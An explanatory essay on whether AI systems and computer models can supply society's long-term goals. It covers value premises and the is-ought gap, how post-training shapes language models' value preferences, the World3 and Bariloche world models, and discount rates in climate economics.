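# Using AI to choose society's long-term goals: criteria for survival and equity, and the limits of machine value judgements

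## What it means to ask a machine for society's goals

Asking a machine for society's goals means asking a computer model or an AI chatbot, for example, what logical criteria humanity could follow to survive and be fair. A criterion is a rule for ranking possible futures or policies. The practice goes back at least to 1972, when researchers used a computer model of population, industry and natural resources to argue that the world had to stop growing. Today the machine is usually a language model, an AI system that developers train to continue text and then train further to answer as an assistant.

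In a poll on its website, *60 years from now, humanity has a collective and meaningful shared purpose*, the AI vendor Opper asked six models to suppose that a shared purpose had mostly united humanity and that people largely agreed it was ethically sound, and then to say what the purpose was. Five of the six, all since superseded, proposed some form of stewardship of life. The sixth, Grok 4.1 Fast, proposed settling other planets, though the site counted it as agreeing with the rest. GPT-5.4 began by saying that a unifying purpose had to be morally defensible across cultures, practically urgent, emotionally meaningful and open-ended. Its answer contains no calculation, though a reader could easily take such a list of conditions for the result of one. The question also assumed that people agreed, which is the hardest part.

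### Final and instrumental goals

A person wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it serves another goal. In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle used the example of bridle-making, which serves riding, which in turn serves military strategy. He argued that if people chose everything for the sake of something further, the chain would go on forever and desire would be empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives a more everyday example. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually we reach something for which the only explanation left is that it just is good, and that is a final good.

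Philosophers have given very different answers about what is valuable for its own sake. William Frankena's well-known list of candidates, which the encyclopedia reprints, includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, a just distribution of goods, and adventure and novelty. It has no explicit entry for wild nature, which some people value for itself.

A capable AI system can do a great deal for the lower links of such a chain. It can estimate whether a tax would cut emissions or a vaccine programme would stop an outbreak. Whether more capability also helps at the top is less clear. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, took intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argued that more or less any amount of it could go with more or less any final goal. He imagined a brilliant machine whose sole aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay.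 (Survival is a useful means to almost any goal, so its presence on a list reveals little about the final goals behind it.)

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence and values are not separate in language models, because the models absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. He may well be right, but a system can absorb people's values without learning which of them should take priority when they conflict.

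### From "is" to "ought"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked, in the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that writers on morality start with statements about what is and then slide, without notice, into statements about what ought to be. He wanted them to explain how the second kind could follow from the first. Take this argument:

- Policy P would lower the chance of human extinction.
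- Therefore governments ought to adopt policy P.

The conclusion does not follow. Someone could accept the first line and reject the second without contradicting themselves, for instance because P would require forced labour. The argument becomes valid with one more line:

- Governments ought to adopt any policy that lowers the chance of human extinction.

That line is a value premise, a claim about what is good, fair or permitted that the argument needs but facts alone do not establish. As it stands, it is a bad premise because it would justify any cruelty in exchange for a tiny reduction in risk. Adding "at acceptable cost" makes it plausible, but still requires a value judgement about what is acceptable.

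Scholars disagree about what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is the logical one above, which R. M. Hare and others called "Hume's Law". Some interpreters instead take Hume to mean that people first discover virtue and vice through feeling and can then draw particular moral conclusions from facts. On that reading too, moral reasoning has to start from something other than fact.

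Another response to the gap is to define "good" as "whatever adds to the well-being of conscious creatures", so that facts about well-being become facts about goodness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G. E. Moore objected that one can always intelligibly ask whether a thing with some such natural property is good, which would make no sense if the definition were correct. Philosophers still dispute whether his argument succeeds. For anyone planning a society, the definition also leaves open how to add one creature's well-being to another's.

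Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that a machine could not avoid these problems by learning from people, because people's choices show only what they choose, and they can be mistaken. Somebody must still decide which data the system learns from, including whether to use the behaviour of cruel people. Gabriel also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had little all their lives may come to want little. A system that took those wants at face value could prolong their deprivation.

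### Five places where values enter

A program that ranks futures needs an objective function, the quantity to be maximized or minimized. Writing one requires five choices. An answer in prose depends on the same choices, but they are harder to see.

One question is whose interests count. Gabriel asks whether to include those of animals and people not yet born. The site reported unanimity in Opper's poll, but the answers differed on this point. GPT-5.4 wrote of dignified lives for all people, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote of every sentient being. Including every sentient being would presumably rule out much of present-day farming.

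Society's goals also depend on what counts as good for those included. This could be pleasure, getting what they want, or a list of goods such as health, education and autonomy. Gabriel thinks disagreement here is fairly narrow, since most people accept a core of human well-being. That seems right for food and shelter but more doubtful for autonomy, which societies rank very differently against family or faith.

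A planner must also choose an aggregation rule, the method that combines many people's interests or opinions into one ranking. The planner might add up everyone's well-being, give priority to the worst-off, or hold a vote. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that values have to be combined somehow before developers can turn them into an objective function. It rejects averaging and popularity, and favours a process of moral learning in which people move to values they recognise as wiser. This process is an unusual aggregation rule, and it needs its own defence.

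The criteria also need weights. Heylighen asks whether sustainability is three times as important as safety or one and a half times, and whether one can add the scores at all. He concludes that in practice no algorithm can calculate each option's value precisely and objectively.

Planners also face choices about time and risk. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a calculation reduces the value of future benefits, and its pure time part reduces their value only because they come later. Toby Ord, whom Gabriel quotes, holds that people matter equally whenever they live, which would make the pure time part zero. Between two options with the same expected number of deaths, a planner may prefer the one with a lower chance of very many deaths at once. This preference is called catastrophe aversion, and nobody can determine from death statistics whether it is correct.

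Finally, some acts may be wrong however much good they do. Gabriel's example is using an innocent person as a scapegoat to avert violence. Rights against such acts are hard to reconcile with machines that maximise. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, has much the same structure as utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Engineers can add constraints, but Gabriel notes that the most promising method requires them to specify every constraint beforehand and tends to enforce them only approximately.

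### A constructed example

Suppose an AI system answers the opening question with four goals: avoid extinction, stay within ecological limits, meet everyone's basic needs, and keep options open. The table breaks each goal into its parts.

| Item | Facts it relies on | Value premise | Weight left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid extinction | How likely each danger is, and how far each measure reduces it | Humanity's continued existence is good | How much present welfare to give up for a small cut in risk |
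| Stay within ecological limits | How much damage soils, oceans and climate can absorb | It is wrong to leave later people a damaged planet | How wide a safety margin to keep, and who cuts back |
| Meet basic needs | What people need to live, and how many lack it | Everyone has a claim to these things | Whether needs come strictly first or trade against the other items |
| Keep options open | Which decisions nobody can reverse | Later people should be able to choose for themselves | How much benefit to forgo for options that may go unused |

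The word "fair" in the question covers two kinds of equity, or fair distribution. Basic needs concern equity between people now living, while ecological limits mostly concern equity between generations. Few people would object to any single goal, but choosing becomes difficult when a government can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A lowers the chance of human extinction over the next ten years by one in a thousand. Programme B meets the basic needs of 300 million people who would otherwise go without.

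A prevents an expected 8 million deaths (0.001 × 8 billion people alive). Choosing A therefore implies that preventing one death is worth at least as much as meeting the needs of 37.5 people (300 million ÷ 8 million). The four-item answer does not include a number for this trade-off.

If we also count future people, and another 100 billion would live if humanity got through the decade, A's expected benefit rises to 108 million lives and the break-even figure falls to about 2.8. If we then apply a pure time discount of 1% a year and assume those later lives are 300 years away on average, each counts for about a twentieth of a present life. A's benefit falls to about 13 million lives, and the break-even figure rises to 23.

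A minister who thinks that preventing one death matters as much as meeting the needs of ten people should pick B in the first calculation, A in the second and B again in the third, although the facts about both programmes stay the same. The calculations also count a life that never begins as a loss equal to a life cut short, which many people deny. If A required the government to seize a small community's homes, anyone who believes such seizures are never permissible would reject A without doing the calculation.

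### What "principled" could mean

People who want "logical" or "principled" criteria may be asking only for consistency. Preferences are consistent, or coherent, when they do not contradict one another, so that one scale of value can represent them. Consistency is useful because contradictory goals give no guidance, but even strange goals can be consistent. Bostrom discusses a character, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man could plan flawlessly around that indifference, and the sand-counting machine's goals are also consistent.

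A more demanding request is for criteria derived from stated axioms, which are basic conditions that a criterion must meet. Critics can then see which condition to dispute. But a proof gives its conclusion only as much support as the axioms have, and attractive axioms can turn out to be incompatible. Gabriel points to the line of results that Kenneth Arrow pioneered, which show that any rule for consistently ranking outcomes from individual people's rankings must break some very mild condition. Similar results exist for choices that affect how many people live and how well they live.

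"Principled" may also mean acceptable to those affected, which is the sense Gabriel favours. He draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably insist on safe AI, and might demand that it benefit the worst-off most. Some agreement already exists. John P. Nelson, in Issues in Science and Technology's *What Do We Want From AI?*, cites a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens in which over 90% supported freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety. He proposes public deliberation to find more agreement.

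Agreement declines quickly once principles become specific, though. Nelson notes that everyone supports fairness in the abstract, but that Americans fight over affirmative action. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles but differed substantively over what those principles meant. Long-term goals raise a further problem because most of the people they affect are not yet alive to accept or refuse them.

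The remaining sense is that the criteria are true. Moral realists hold that there are facts about what is good, and if they are right, a machine might one day help to find them. Gabriel is agnostic about that. He objects that people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs, so even someone who had the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, and building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it. Being correct does not give someone legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others. A realist can fairly answer that Gabriel's alternative also rests on a moral conviction, that people are free and equal. The case for his alternative therefore has to be that more people share that conviction than share any complete moral theory.

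### Where a language model's answer comes from

A language model produces its list differently. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in billions of passages of human writing. Heylighen says this training strengthens the connections behind each successful prediction and weakens the others, until the network encodes the regularities of human language, including how people write about humanity's future. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on example questions and answers, then train it on judgements about which of two answers is better. When asked for criteria, the finished model generates a reply word by word, based on everything it has learned and the wording of the question. It can reason at length and run calculations, but its value premises come from the training material and the prompt. Heylighen concludes that such systems have no inherent values and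 that their preferences are acquired.

Post-training can shift those preferences a good deal. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 value-laden questions to models at successive points in their training. Fine-tuning a small Llama 3 model on real chatbot conversations raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on synthetic instructions moved it towards supporting immigration instead. Later training on preferred and rejected answers usually changed little, because in the standard datasets both answers express nearly the same values.

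In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and trained models on blends from 0% to 100% of one group's opinions. On the questions covered in training, the models' answers leaned further than the data did. Reasoning before answering reduced this exaggeration, but the answers still followed the blend. Smaller models trained on a leaning model's outputs picked up its preferences even when those outputs contained no explicit opinion questions. When several chatbots all recommend stewardship, overlapping training material may therefore explain their agreement just as well as any insight into what humanity should want.

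## The Limits to Growth and its two criteria for a lasting world

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), the best-known early attempt to study humanity's future by computer, sets out its two value premises in a numbered list, whereas a language model's are scattered through its training text. The book describes World3, a model of the world economy and environment. Meadows and colleagues wrote it for the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and civil servants that the Italian industrial manager Aurelio Peccei first brought together in Rome in 1968. The Volkswagen Foundation paid for the research.

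The Limits to Growth used system dynamics, a method for simulating how the parts of a system affect one another over time. Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded the method, and in the summer of 1970 he presented a prototype world model to the Club of Rome. A team at MIT led by Dennis Meadows then developed it into the World3 model.

### How World3 works

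World3 follows five basic quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Most of them behave like water in a tank. The amount in the tank is a stock, and the flows in and out change it. For the two stocks that drive growth, the rules are:

- population next year = population now + births − deaths
- industrial capital next year = capital now + investment − depreciation (the machines and factories that wear out)

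The flows depend on the other quantities. Deaths rise when food or health services per person fall, and desired family size falls a generation or two after industrial output per person rises. World3 has about a hundred such causal links, which the team took from the research literature and from specialists. They used global data to put numbers on the links where it existed, but some numbers were guesses. For example, almost nobody had measured how worldwide pollution affects length of life, so the team tried several curves and found that the choice hardly altered the overall pattern. They settled on one in which a tenfold rise in pollution has almost no effect and a hundredfold rise greatly shortens lives.

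A feedback loop is a chain of causes that leads back to where it began. This one matters most for the model's best-known result:

1. Factories produce goods, including the machines for more factories.
2. Production uses up nonrenewable resources.
3. As reserves shrink, obtaining the same amount of a resource takes more capital.
4. That leaves less output to invest in new factories.
5. Once investment falls below depreciation, the stock of factories shrinks, and production shrinks with it.

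Suppose 100 factories produce enough each year to build 12 new ones, while 7 wear out, so the stock grows by 5. If mining later takes up half of that building capacity, only 6 new factories replace the 7 lost, and the stock starts to shrink even though each factory works as well as before.

In the "standard run", Meadows and colleagues assumed that human values and the way the economy worked would stay much as they had been for a century. Industry grows until this loop makes it shrink. Farming and services then decline too, because they depend on industry for fertilizer, energy and hospital equipment. Population keeps rising for a while because a young population goes on having children, then falls as hunger and poor health care raise the death rate. The team did not consider the exact dates or quantities meaningful, so they left the vertical scales off their graphs. But they were confident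 that without major change growth would stop before 2100.

The standard run assumes enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, for example, that supply lasts only about 72 years, and a 500-year supply lasts about 94. When the team doubled the resources in the model, industry grew for a few more years and pollution caused the collapse instead.

### Where the two criteria came from

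The team then looked for a "better" computer run. Meadows and colleagues distinguished between two sets of values. Those inside the model's causal links, such as how many children families want at a given income, belong to the world's people, and the team tried to estimate them from evidence. The values used to rank one run above another are the personal values of the modeller or the audience. Their own criteria were that the world be "sustainable without sudden and uncontrollable collapse" and "capable of satisfying the basic material requirements of all of its people".

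World3 did not produce either criterion. A planner who cared only about total consumption up to 2000 could have used the same program to pick a run that collapses later. The book hardly argues for the criteria, presumably because few readers would object to preventing famine, and this is a fair reason for adopting them as a minimum. However, a slow decline would meet the first criterion. The second is a modest standard of equity between people living at the same time, since it sets a floor but permits any amount of inequality above it.

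Many futures meet both criteria, so choosing among them requires further preferences. A population can stay constant with many births and early deaths or with few births and long lives. The Limits to Growth chose long lives because everyone seems to want one. It also had to choose how long the stable state should last, because a longer duration means lower sustainable levels of population and capital. It suggested 70 years, the expected lifetime of a well-fed child born at the time. This is a judgement about equity between generations, which economists usually make with a discount rate instead of a cut-off date.

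### What the stable world required

Holding population constant from 1975 was not enough in the model. Industry grew even faster, used up the resources, and the death rate rose. Halting the growth of industrial capital as well, from 1985, prevented the severe collapse, but resource shortages eventually wore the system down. The run that lasted combined these assumptions:

- **Births:** from 1975, the number of babies born each year equals the expected number of deaths.
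- **Investment:** industrial capital grows until 1990, after which investment only replaces what wears out.
- **Technology:** resource use and pollution per unit of output fall to a quarter of their 1970 levels, and machines and buildings last longer.
- **Preferences:** people want more education and health care and fewer manufactured goods.
- **Farming:** society puts capital into food and soil conservation even where the investment would not pay.

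In this run, the average person lives almost 70 years, has more than twice as much food as in 1970 and has an income of about $1,800, three times the world average when the book appeared. World population stays only slightly above its level at that time.

Meadows and colleagues described the rule on births as an experimental device, not necessarily a recommendation. They also tried a gentler version, in which everyone has perfectly effective birth control, couples want two children on average, and the economy aims to hold industrial output per person at about its 1975 level. Population grows much larger before levelling off, and people are poorer than in the first stable run but still better off than the 1970 average. If the same policies begin in 2000 instead of 1975, resources are severely depleted, because the world uses about as much in those 25 years as it would have used in 125 years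 under the earlier start.

*The Limits to Growth* acknowledged that a stable world would trade away some freedoms, including the freedom to have any number of children, for others such as freedom from hunger. Neither criterion mentions such freedoms. Someone who believes that no government may limit births could accept every equation in World3, and both criteria as goals, and still reject a policy that imposed such a limit.

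### A test of fairness with only averages

The second criterion is about *all* people, but World3 contains a single population with the average characteristics of everyone alive, and no countries, rich or poor. Meadows and colleagues wrote that inequalities in food, resources and capital were implicit in the data, but that the model did not calculate them.

An average income of $1,800 could mean that everyone receives $1,800, or that a tenth of humanity receives $9,000 each and the rest $1,000. If basic needs cost $1,200, the first world meets the criterion, but the second fails it because nine people in ten can't cover their needs. World3 would produce the same income line for both. The model could show whether there would be enough for everyone if people shared it, which the criterion requires, but not whether everyone would actually receive enough.

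*The Limits to Growth* acknowledges that some people in its stable world would stay malnourished if traditional inequalities persisted. It responds by shifting capital to farming, which raises the average amount of food per person. But its account of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops, suggests that the extra food may not reach the hungry. In Mexico, agricultural production grew by 5% a year between 1940 and 1960, and 3% of farms accounted for 80% of the increase. During the 1950s, the average landless labourer went from working 194 days a year to 100, and his real income fell from $68 to $56.

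Meadows and colleagues nevertheless thought equality more likely in a stable world. They argued that population growth was the greatest obstacle to sharing, and that once growth ended the rich could no longer put off the poor by promising them more later. They conceded that they had no formal model of social conditions in such a world. The opposite could also happen, since the rich may resist redistribution harder when their own incomes have stopped growing.

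### Critics of the model

The Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex answered *The Limits to Growth* in 1973 with a book, *Thinking about the future*, in which Cole, Freeman and colleagues examined World3 sector by sector, from mineral resources to pollution. Christopher Freeman titled the opening chapter "Malthus with a computer", after the English economist who argued that population tends to outrun food. As *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025) recounts, the book later appeared outside Britain as *Models of Doom*.

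According to Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, the Sussex group's main complaint was that the study underestimated human inventiveness. Economists including Robert Solow added that World3 had no prices, so it left out the way a scarce metal becomes more expensive and gives people a reason to find substitutes. William Nordhaus (1973) criticized the method itself, charging that system dynamics makes "measurements without data" (quoted in Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023, *Recalibration of limits to growth*).

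Meadows and colleagues had anticipated much of this in the original book. They answered the objection about data by arguing that the structure of the feedback loops determines whether a system grows, oscillates or collapses, and that exact numbers mostly affect the timing. Politicians would act on some model in any case, and their mental models rest on the same incomplete information, with hidden assumptions. They answered the objection about technology by arguing that removing one limit only lets growth continue until it reaches the next. The Club of Rome's sponsors said the same to early readers who expected big new mineral discoveries, but acknowledged that a few extra decades might give people time to find remedies.

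The reply on data is valid but incomplete, because a model with the wrong structure would mislead as much as one with the wrong numbers, and leaving out prices affects the structure. Herrington argues in the model's defence that governments have not introduced the resource taxes Solow expected, and still subsidize fossil fuels heavily. That counts against Solow's political forecast but has little bearing on whether high prices lead firms to substitute one material for another. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book with three others, later admitted that fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed. He came to expect pollution, especially greenhouse gases, to end growth instead.

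How far technology can offset growth depends mainly on whether it improves once or every year. A one-time cut of three quarters in resource use per unit of output offsets about 47 years of growth at 3%. Efficiency that improves as fast as output grows offsets that growth for as long as the improvement lasts. In one scenario run on the 2004 version of World3, technology advances by 4% a year, and its rising cost eventually causes a decline but not a collapse. The critics had therefore found an assumption that affects the outcome, and running the program again could not settle whether it was correct.

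These disputes are about facts. A technological optimist can accept both of the book's criteria and still expect growth to satisfy them. Other critics focused on what the model excluded. Some early readers found it "technocratic" because it left out the effects of changes in people's values, and the sponsors readily admitted the point. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that World3's scenarios avoid collapse only through coordinated worldwide control of population, capital and pollution. Because the model omits who owns what and which states hold power, ecological limits look like a management problem that everyone shares equally.

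### The Latin American answer

At a 1970 meeting in Rio de Janeiro to discuss the MIT team's work, the Latin Americans present decided to build their own model, which the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina then developed. In *Catastrophe or New Society?*, Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976) objected to treating catastrophe as a future event when nearly two-thirds of humanity already lived in poverty. They held that the main obstacles were the unequal distribution of power within and between nations, and that environmental damage came from the way societies were organized.

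They called their model explicitly normative, meaning that it started from a goal and looked for a way to reach it. The goal was an egalitarian, essentially socialist society in which all members take part in the decisions that affect them and the economy first meets four basic needs: nutrition, housing, education and health.

World3 had no objective function, and its authors compared finished runs by eye. The Bariloche model's objective was life expectancy at birth, which the program maximized at each point in a run by dividing capital and labour among five sectors (nutrition, housing, education, capital goods, and all other goods and services). Herrera and colleagues chose this measure over national income because it reflects general living conditions. Maximizing it also favours the poor without an explicit fairness rule, since food and clinics add more years to the lives of people who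 lack them. But life expectancy is still an average, and it does not measure political participation, which Herrera and colleagues valued just as highly. Maximizing it separately at each point also gives no direct weight to people born later.

The model split the world into four blocs: the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. The team could then ask how soon each bloc could meet its people's basic needs mainly from its own resources, given its initial land, capital and population, a question World3 could not have answered. The split still hid large differences within each bloc. The book pointed out, for example, that privileged minorities in poor countries consumed as much as the rich elsewhere.

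Herrera and colleagues concluded that a world free of misery was materially possible, largely because they started from different assumptions. In a separate study of minerals, energy and pollution, they found no absolute physical limits for the foreseeable future. They used the mathematical model only to test whether each region could reach the goal in a reasonable time. They also assumed that governments everywhere would begin moving towards the new society by 1980, and did not try to explain how this would happen. Finally, they made population growth depend on living conditions, whereas the first stable run in World3 fixed the number of births. Their runs supported the view that improving basic living conditions is the only adequate way to control population growth.

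The Bariloche result does not refute the standard run, because it describes a world after a peaceful revolution, while the standard run describes a world that keeps its habits. Herrera and colleagues also claimed that every long-term forecast is ideological, so there is no justification for separating models that project trends from models that pursue goals. They were right that choosing what to include in a model involves values. But the amount of copper left in the ground does not depend on ideology, and their own case needed a factual finding about resources.

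### Later checks against data

Researchers have since compared World3's scenarios with what happened. Graham Turner's studies between 2008 and 2014 found that the standard run matched the data best. Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model with data on ten variables. For each variable, she counted the scenario that matched the data best as the closest fit, provided it stayed within set margins of error. If scenarios tied, she counted each of them.

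| Scenario | Main assumption | What happens | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (the standard run) | Historical trends continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and very rapid innovation | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilized world | The same technology, and new social priorities | No collapse, and welfare stays high | 3 |

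Herrington concluded that growth would probably halt within about a decade, but that the data could not show whether a collapse would follow. The four scenarios have close scores because they barely diverge before 2020. Data up to then that matched one scenario well usually matched the others fairly well too.

Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model to fit the data instead. Their program repeatedly varied 35 of the model's parameters and kept the values that brought the simulation closer to about 50 years of observations. The overall error was 18% lower than in the standard run, but the new run still ended in collapse through resource depletion, beginning between 2024 and 2030. Some of the fitted values are hard to believe, such as 102% of working-age people being in the labour force. The fit also worsened for the two variables closest to the second criterion, food per person and human welfare,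 and the error for human welfare doubled.

In a January blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, Warm (2026) reran the recalibrated model and found that it predicted a sharp drop in industrial output by 2025, which had not happened. Warm blamed data distorted by the Covid-19 pandemic, raised the initial stock of resources by about a fifth to match world vehicle production, and obtained a peak at around the present. Vehicle production alone is weak evidence for the whole world economy. The forecast also becomes very hard to refute if modellers can move the date each time it passes.

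Even an excellent fit would leave the most important part of the model, the collapse, untested. Nebel and colleagues say that the model's equations hold only while the curves are rising, since people would reorganize their economies during a collapse, and that regional differences would by then be too great for world averages to be useful. Nor could any fit justify the criteria, because, as Hume argued, facts about what is don't establish what ought to be. A well-tested model could show how much growth, or how many births, people would have to give up to meet the criteria. If they had to give up little, far fewer people would have reason to object. ICREA's *50 years after the Limits to Growth report*, a summary from a Catalan research institution, describes newer findings that suggest everyone could have decent living standards with a fraction of the materials and energy used today.

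Modellers have also begun to account for distribution. *Earth for All*, the 2022 successor to the Club of Rome's book, uses a model that, according to Nebel and colleagues, includes regions and a measure of social inequality and tension. Earth4All's *Activity Report* (2026) lists ending poverty and addressing gross inequality as the first two of five "turnarounds" that its favourable scenario requires. Researchers can use such a model to calculate how far a policy narrows the gap between people living at the same time, but they still have to decide how wide a gap is acceptable.

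## How climate models and welfare theory weigh future generations

*The Limits to Growth* set a 70-year cut-off, whereas climate economists use a discount rate. The best-known dispute over that rate began in 2006, when Nicholas Stern, an economist leading a review for the British government, called for deep and early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, recommended modest cuts that would deepen over the decades. They broadly agreed about the science, and Nordhaus attributed their different conclusions to what he called "an extreme assumption about discounting" (quoted in *Debating Climate Economics*).

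Nordhaus's DICE model joins a simple economy to a simple climate. Production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces later production. A program then searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that maximizes a social welfare function, a formula that scores each possible state of society, with higher scores being better. In DICE, this score is the sum of everyone's welfare over the coming centuries, with welfare in later years counting for less. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into DICE, the optimal carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold.

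### Ramsey's formula

*Debating Climate Economics* explains discounting with a loan. At 3% interest, someone who borrows £100 today repays £103 in a year, so £103 in a year has a present value of £100. The discount compounds each year, so over a century a small difference in the rate makes a very large difference to the present value.

Most economists take the rate apart with a formula from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928:

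r = δ + ηg

- r is the discount rate for money, or more exactly for the goods people consume.
- δ (delta) is the pure time part, which marks down welfare only because it comes later.
- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

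The formula comes from asking when an investment breaks even. Suppose society gives up a dollar this year and gets back 1 + r dollars next year. People will then be richer by a factor of 1 + g, so each dollar does less good by a factor of (1 + g)^η. The planner also divides the benefit by 1 + δ because it comes a year later. Gain and loss are equal when 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η, which for small percentages is nearly Ramsey's formula.

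A planner who cares equally about everyone, and so sets δ at zero, will still discount money as long as people keep getting richer. The discount rate can turn negative if people get poorer. In a collapse like the one in World3's standard run, consumption might shrink by 1% a year. With an η of 2 and a δ of 0.1%, the discount rate would then be −1.9%, so a dollar would be worth more later than now.

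The table applies the formula to $1 trillion of climate damage 100 years from now, dividing it by (1 + r)^100. The last two rows mix the two economists' values.

| Values | δ | η | g | r | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |
| Stern's δ, Nordhaus's η and g | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18 billion |
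| Nordhaus's δ, Stern's η and g | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63 billion |

A programme that prevents this damage for $100 billion is worth far more than it costs at Stern's rate and far less at Nordhaus's. δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, although people often describe the dispute as one about δ. The rest comes from differences in forecast growth and in η, which is largely a judgement about equity.

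That judgement also applies to people now living. Consider moving a dollar from someone who lives on $50,000 a year to someone who lives on $10,000. With η at 1 the dollar does five times as much good after the move, and with η at 2 it does 25 times as much. Nordhaus's value thus implies a stronger case for redistribution today than Stern's does, and probably a stronger one than most governments act on. (Economists often use η for aversion to risk as well, though who should bear a risk is a separate question of equity.)

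### Two ways to justify the rate

Stern gave future people's welfare less weight only because they might never be born. His discount rate δ of 0.1% represents the yearly chance that humanity dies out, which leaves about a 90% chance of surviving a century (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). The figure is a rough assumption, since nobody has statistics on human extinction. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century would be only 37%. But the exact rate matters less than Stern's premise that people's welfare counts equally no matter when they are born.

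Partha Dasgupta, another Cambridge economist, objected that such impartiality would require too much sacrifice from people now living. In a simple economy where capital earns 4% a year and nothing else causes growth, the best share of output to save is (r − δ) ÷ ηr. With Stern's values, that share is 97.5%, which would leave people now living almost nothing to consume. Raising η to 2 cuts it to about 49%. The example therefore counts against combining a tiny δ with an η of 1, and someone who wants to treat generations equally can answer it by giving more weight to inequality, which means choosing a higher η.

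Nordhaus chose δ and η so that the formula would match the return people actually earn on capital. His reason was practical. At 5.5%, $4.7 billion invested today grows to $1 trillion in a century. If a government spends $100 billion today to prevent $1 trillion of damage a century from now, later people end up poorer than if it had invested the $100 billion and passed on the proceeds. This is a good argument for comparing climate policy with other investments, but later people will suffer the damage without full compensation unless someone sets up the fund, nobody withdraws from it for 100 years, and money can replace what the damage destroyed.

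His other reason was that a planner should respect people's choices rather than impose a philosopher's ethics on them. But how people save does not settle how governments should treat people not yet born. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that people are impatient only while they are alive, and that "No one is impatiently waiting to be born." It concludes that how much to value future consumption is usually an ethical question. *Discounting Nordhaus* also objects that in classical growth theory the owners of capital do the saving, so a planner who takes δ and η from market returns adopts the owners' preferences and ignores everyone else's.

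Shares have earned much more than safe government bonds, so a planner who takes a discount rate from markets still has to decide which of them a climate policy resembles. Nordhaus's approach works best for projects that pay off within the lifetimes of the people who fund them. For policies that span centuries, his premise that today's savers may set the discount rate for everyone later needs at least as much defence as Stern's.

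### The rates that experts and the US government chose

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked more than 200 experts, mostly economists, what discount rate governments should use for long-term projects. The median answer was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. Most did not derive their answer from Ramsey's simple formula. The most common answer for δ, the rate of pure time preference, was zero. The survey is good evidence of what specialists thought in the mid-2010s, but their training gives them more authority on g, the growth rate of consumption, than on δ.

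Since 2003, US agencies had worked from the White House's guidance document, Circular A-4. It instructs them to use discount rates of both 3% and 7% and to count domestic effects, not global ones, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric*. The 3% rate represents how consumers trade the present against the future, and the 7% rate represents what private investment earns. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth $52 billion today at 3% and $1.2 billion at 7%.

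The White House's Council of Economic Advisers (2017) argued for lower discount rates, partly because real interest rates had fallen around the world. It also cited newer theory about uncertainty. For example, if the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a dollar in 100 years is worth either 37 cents or less than one cent today, which averages about 19 cents. A constant rate of 1.7% gives the same result. This is well below the 3% midpoint because nearly all of the average value comes from the 1% case.

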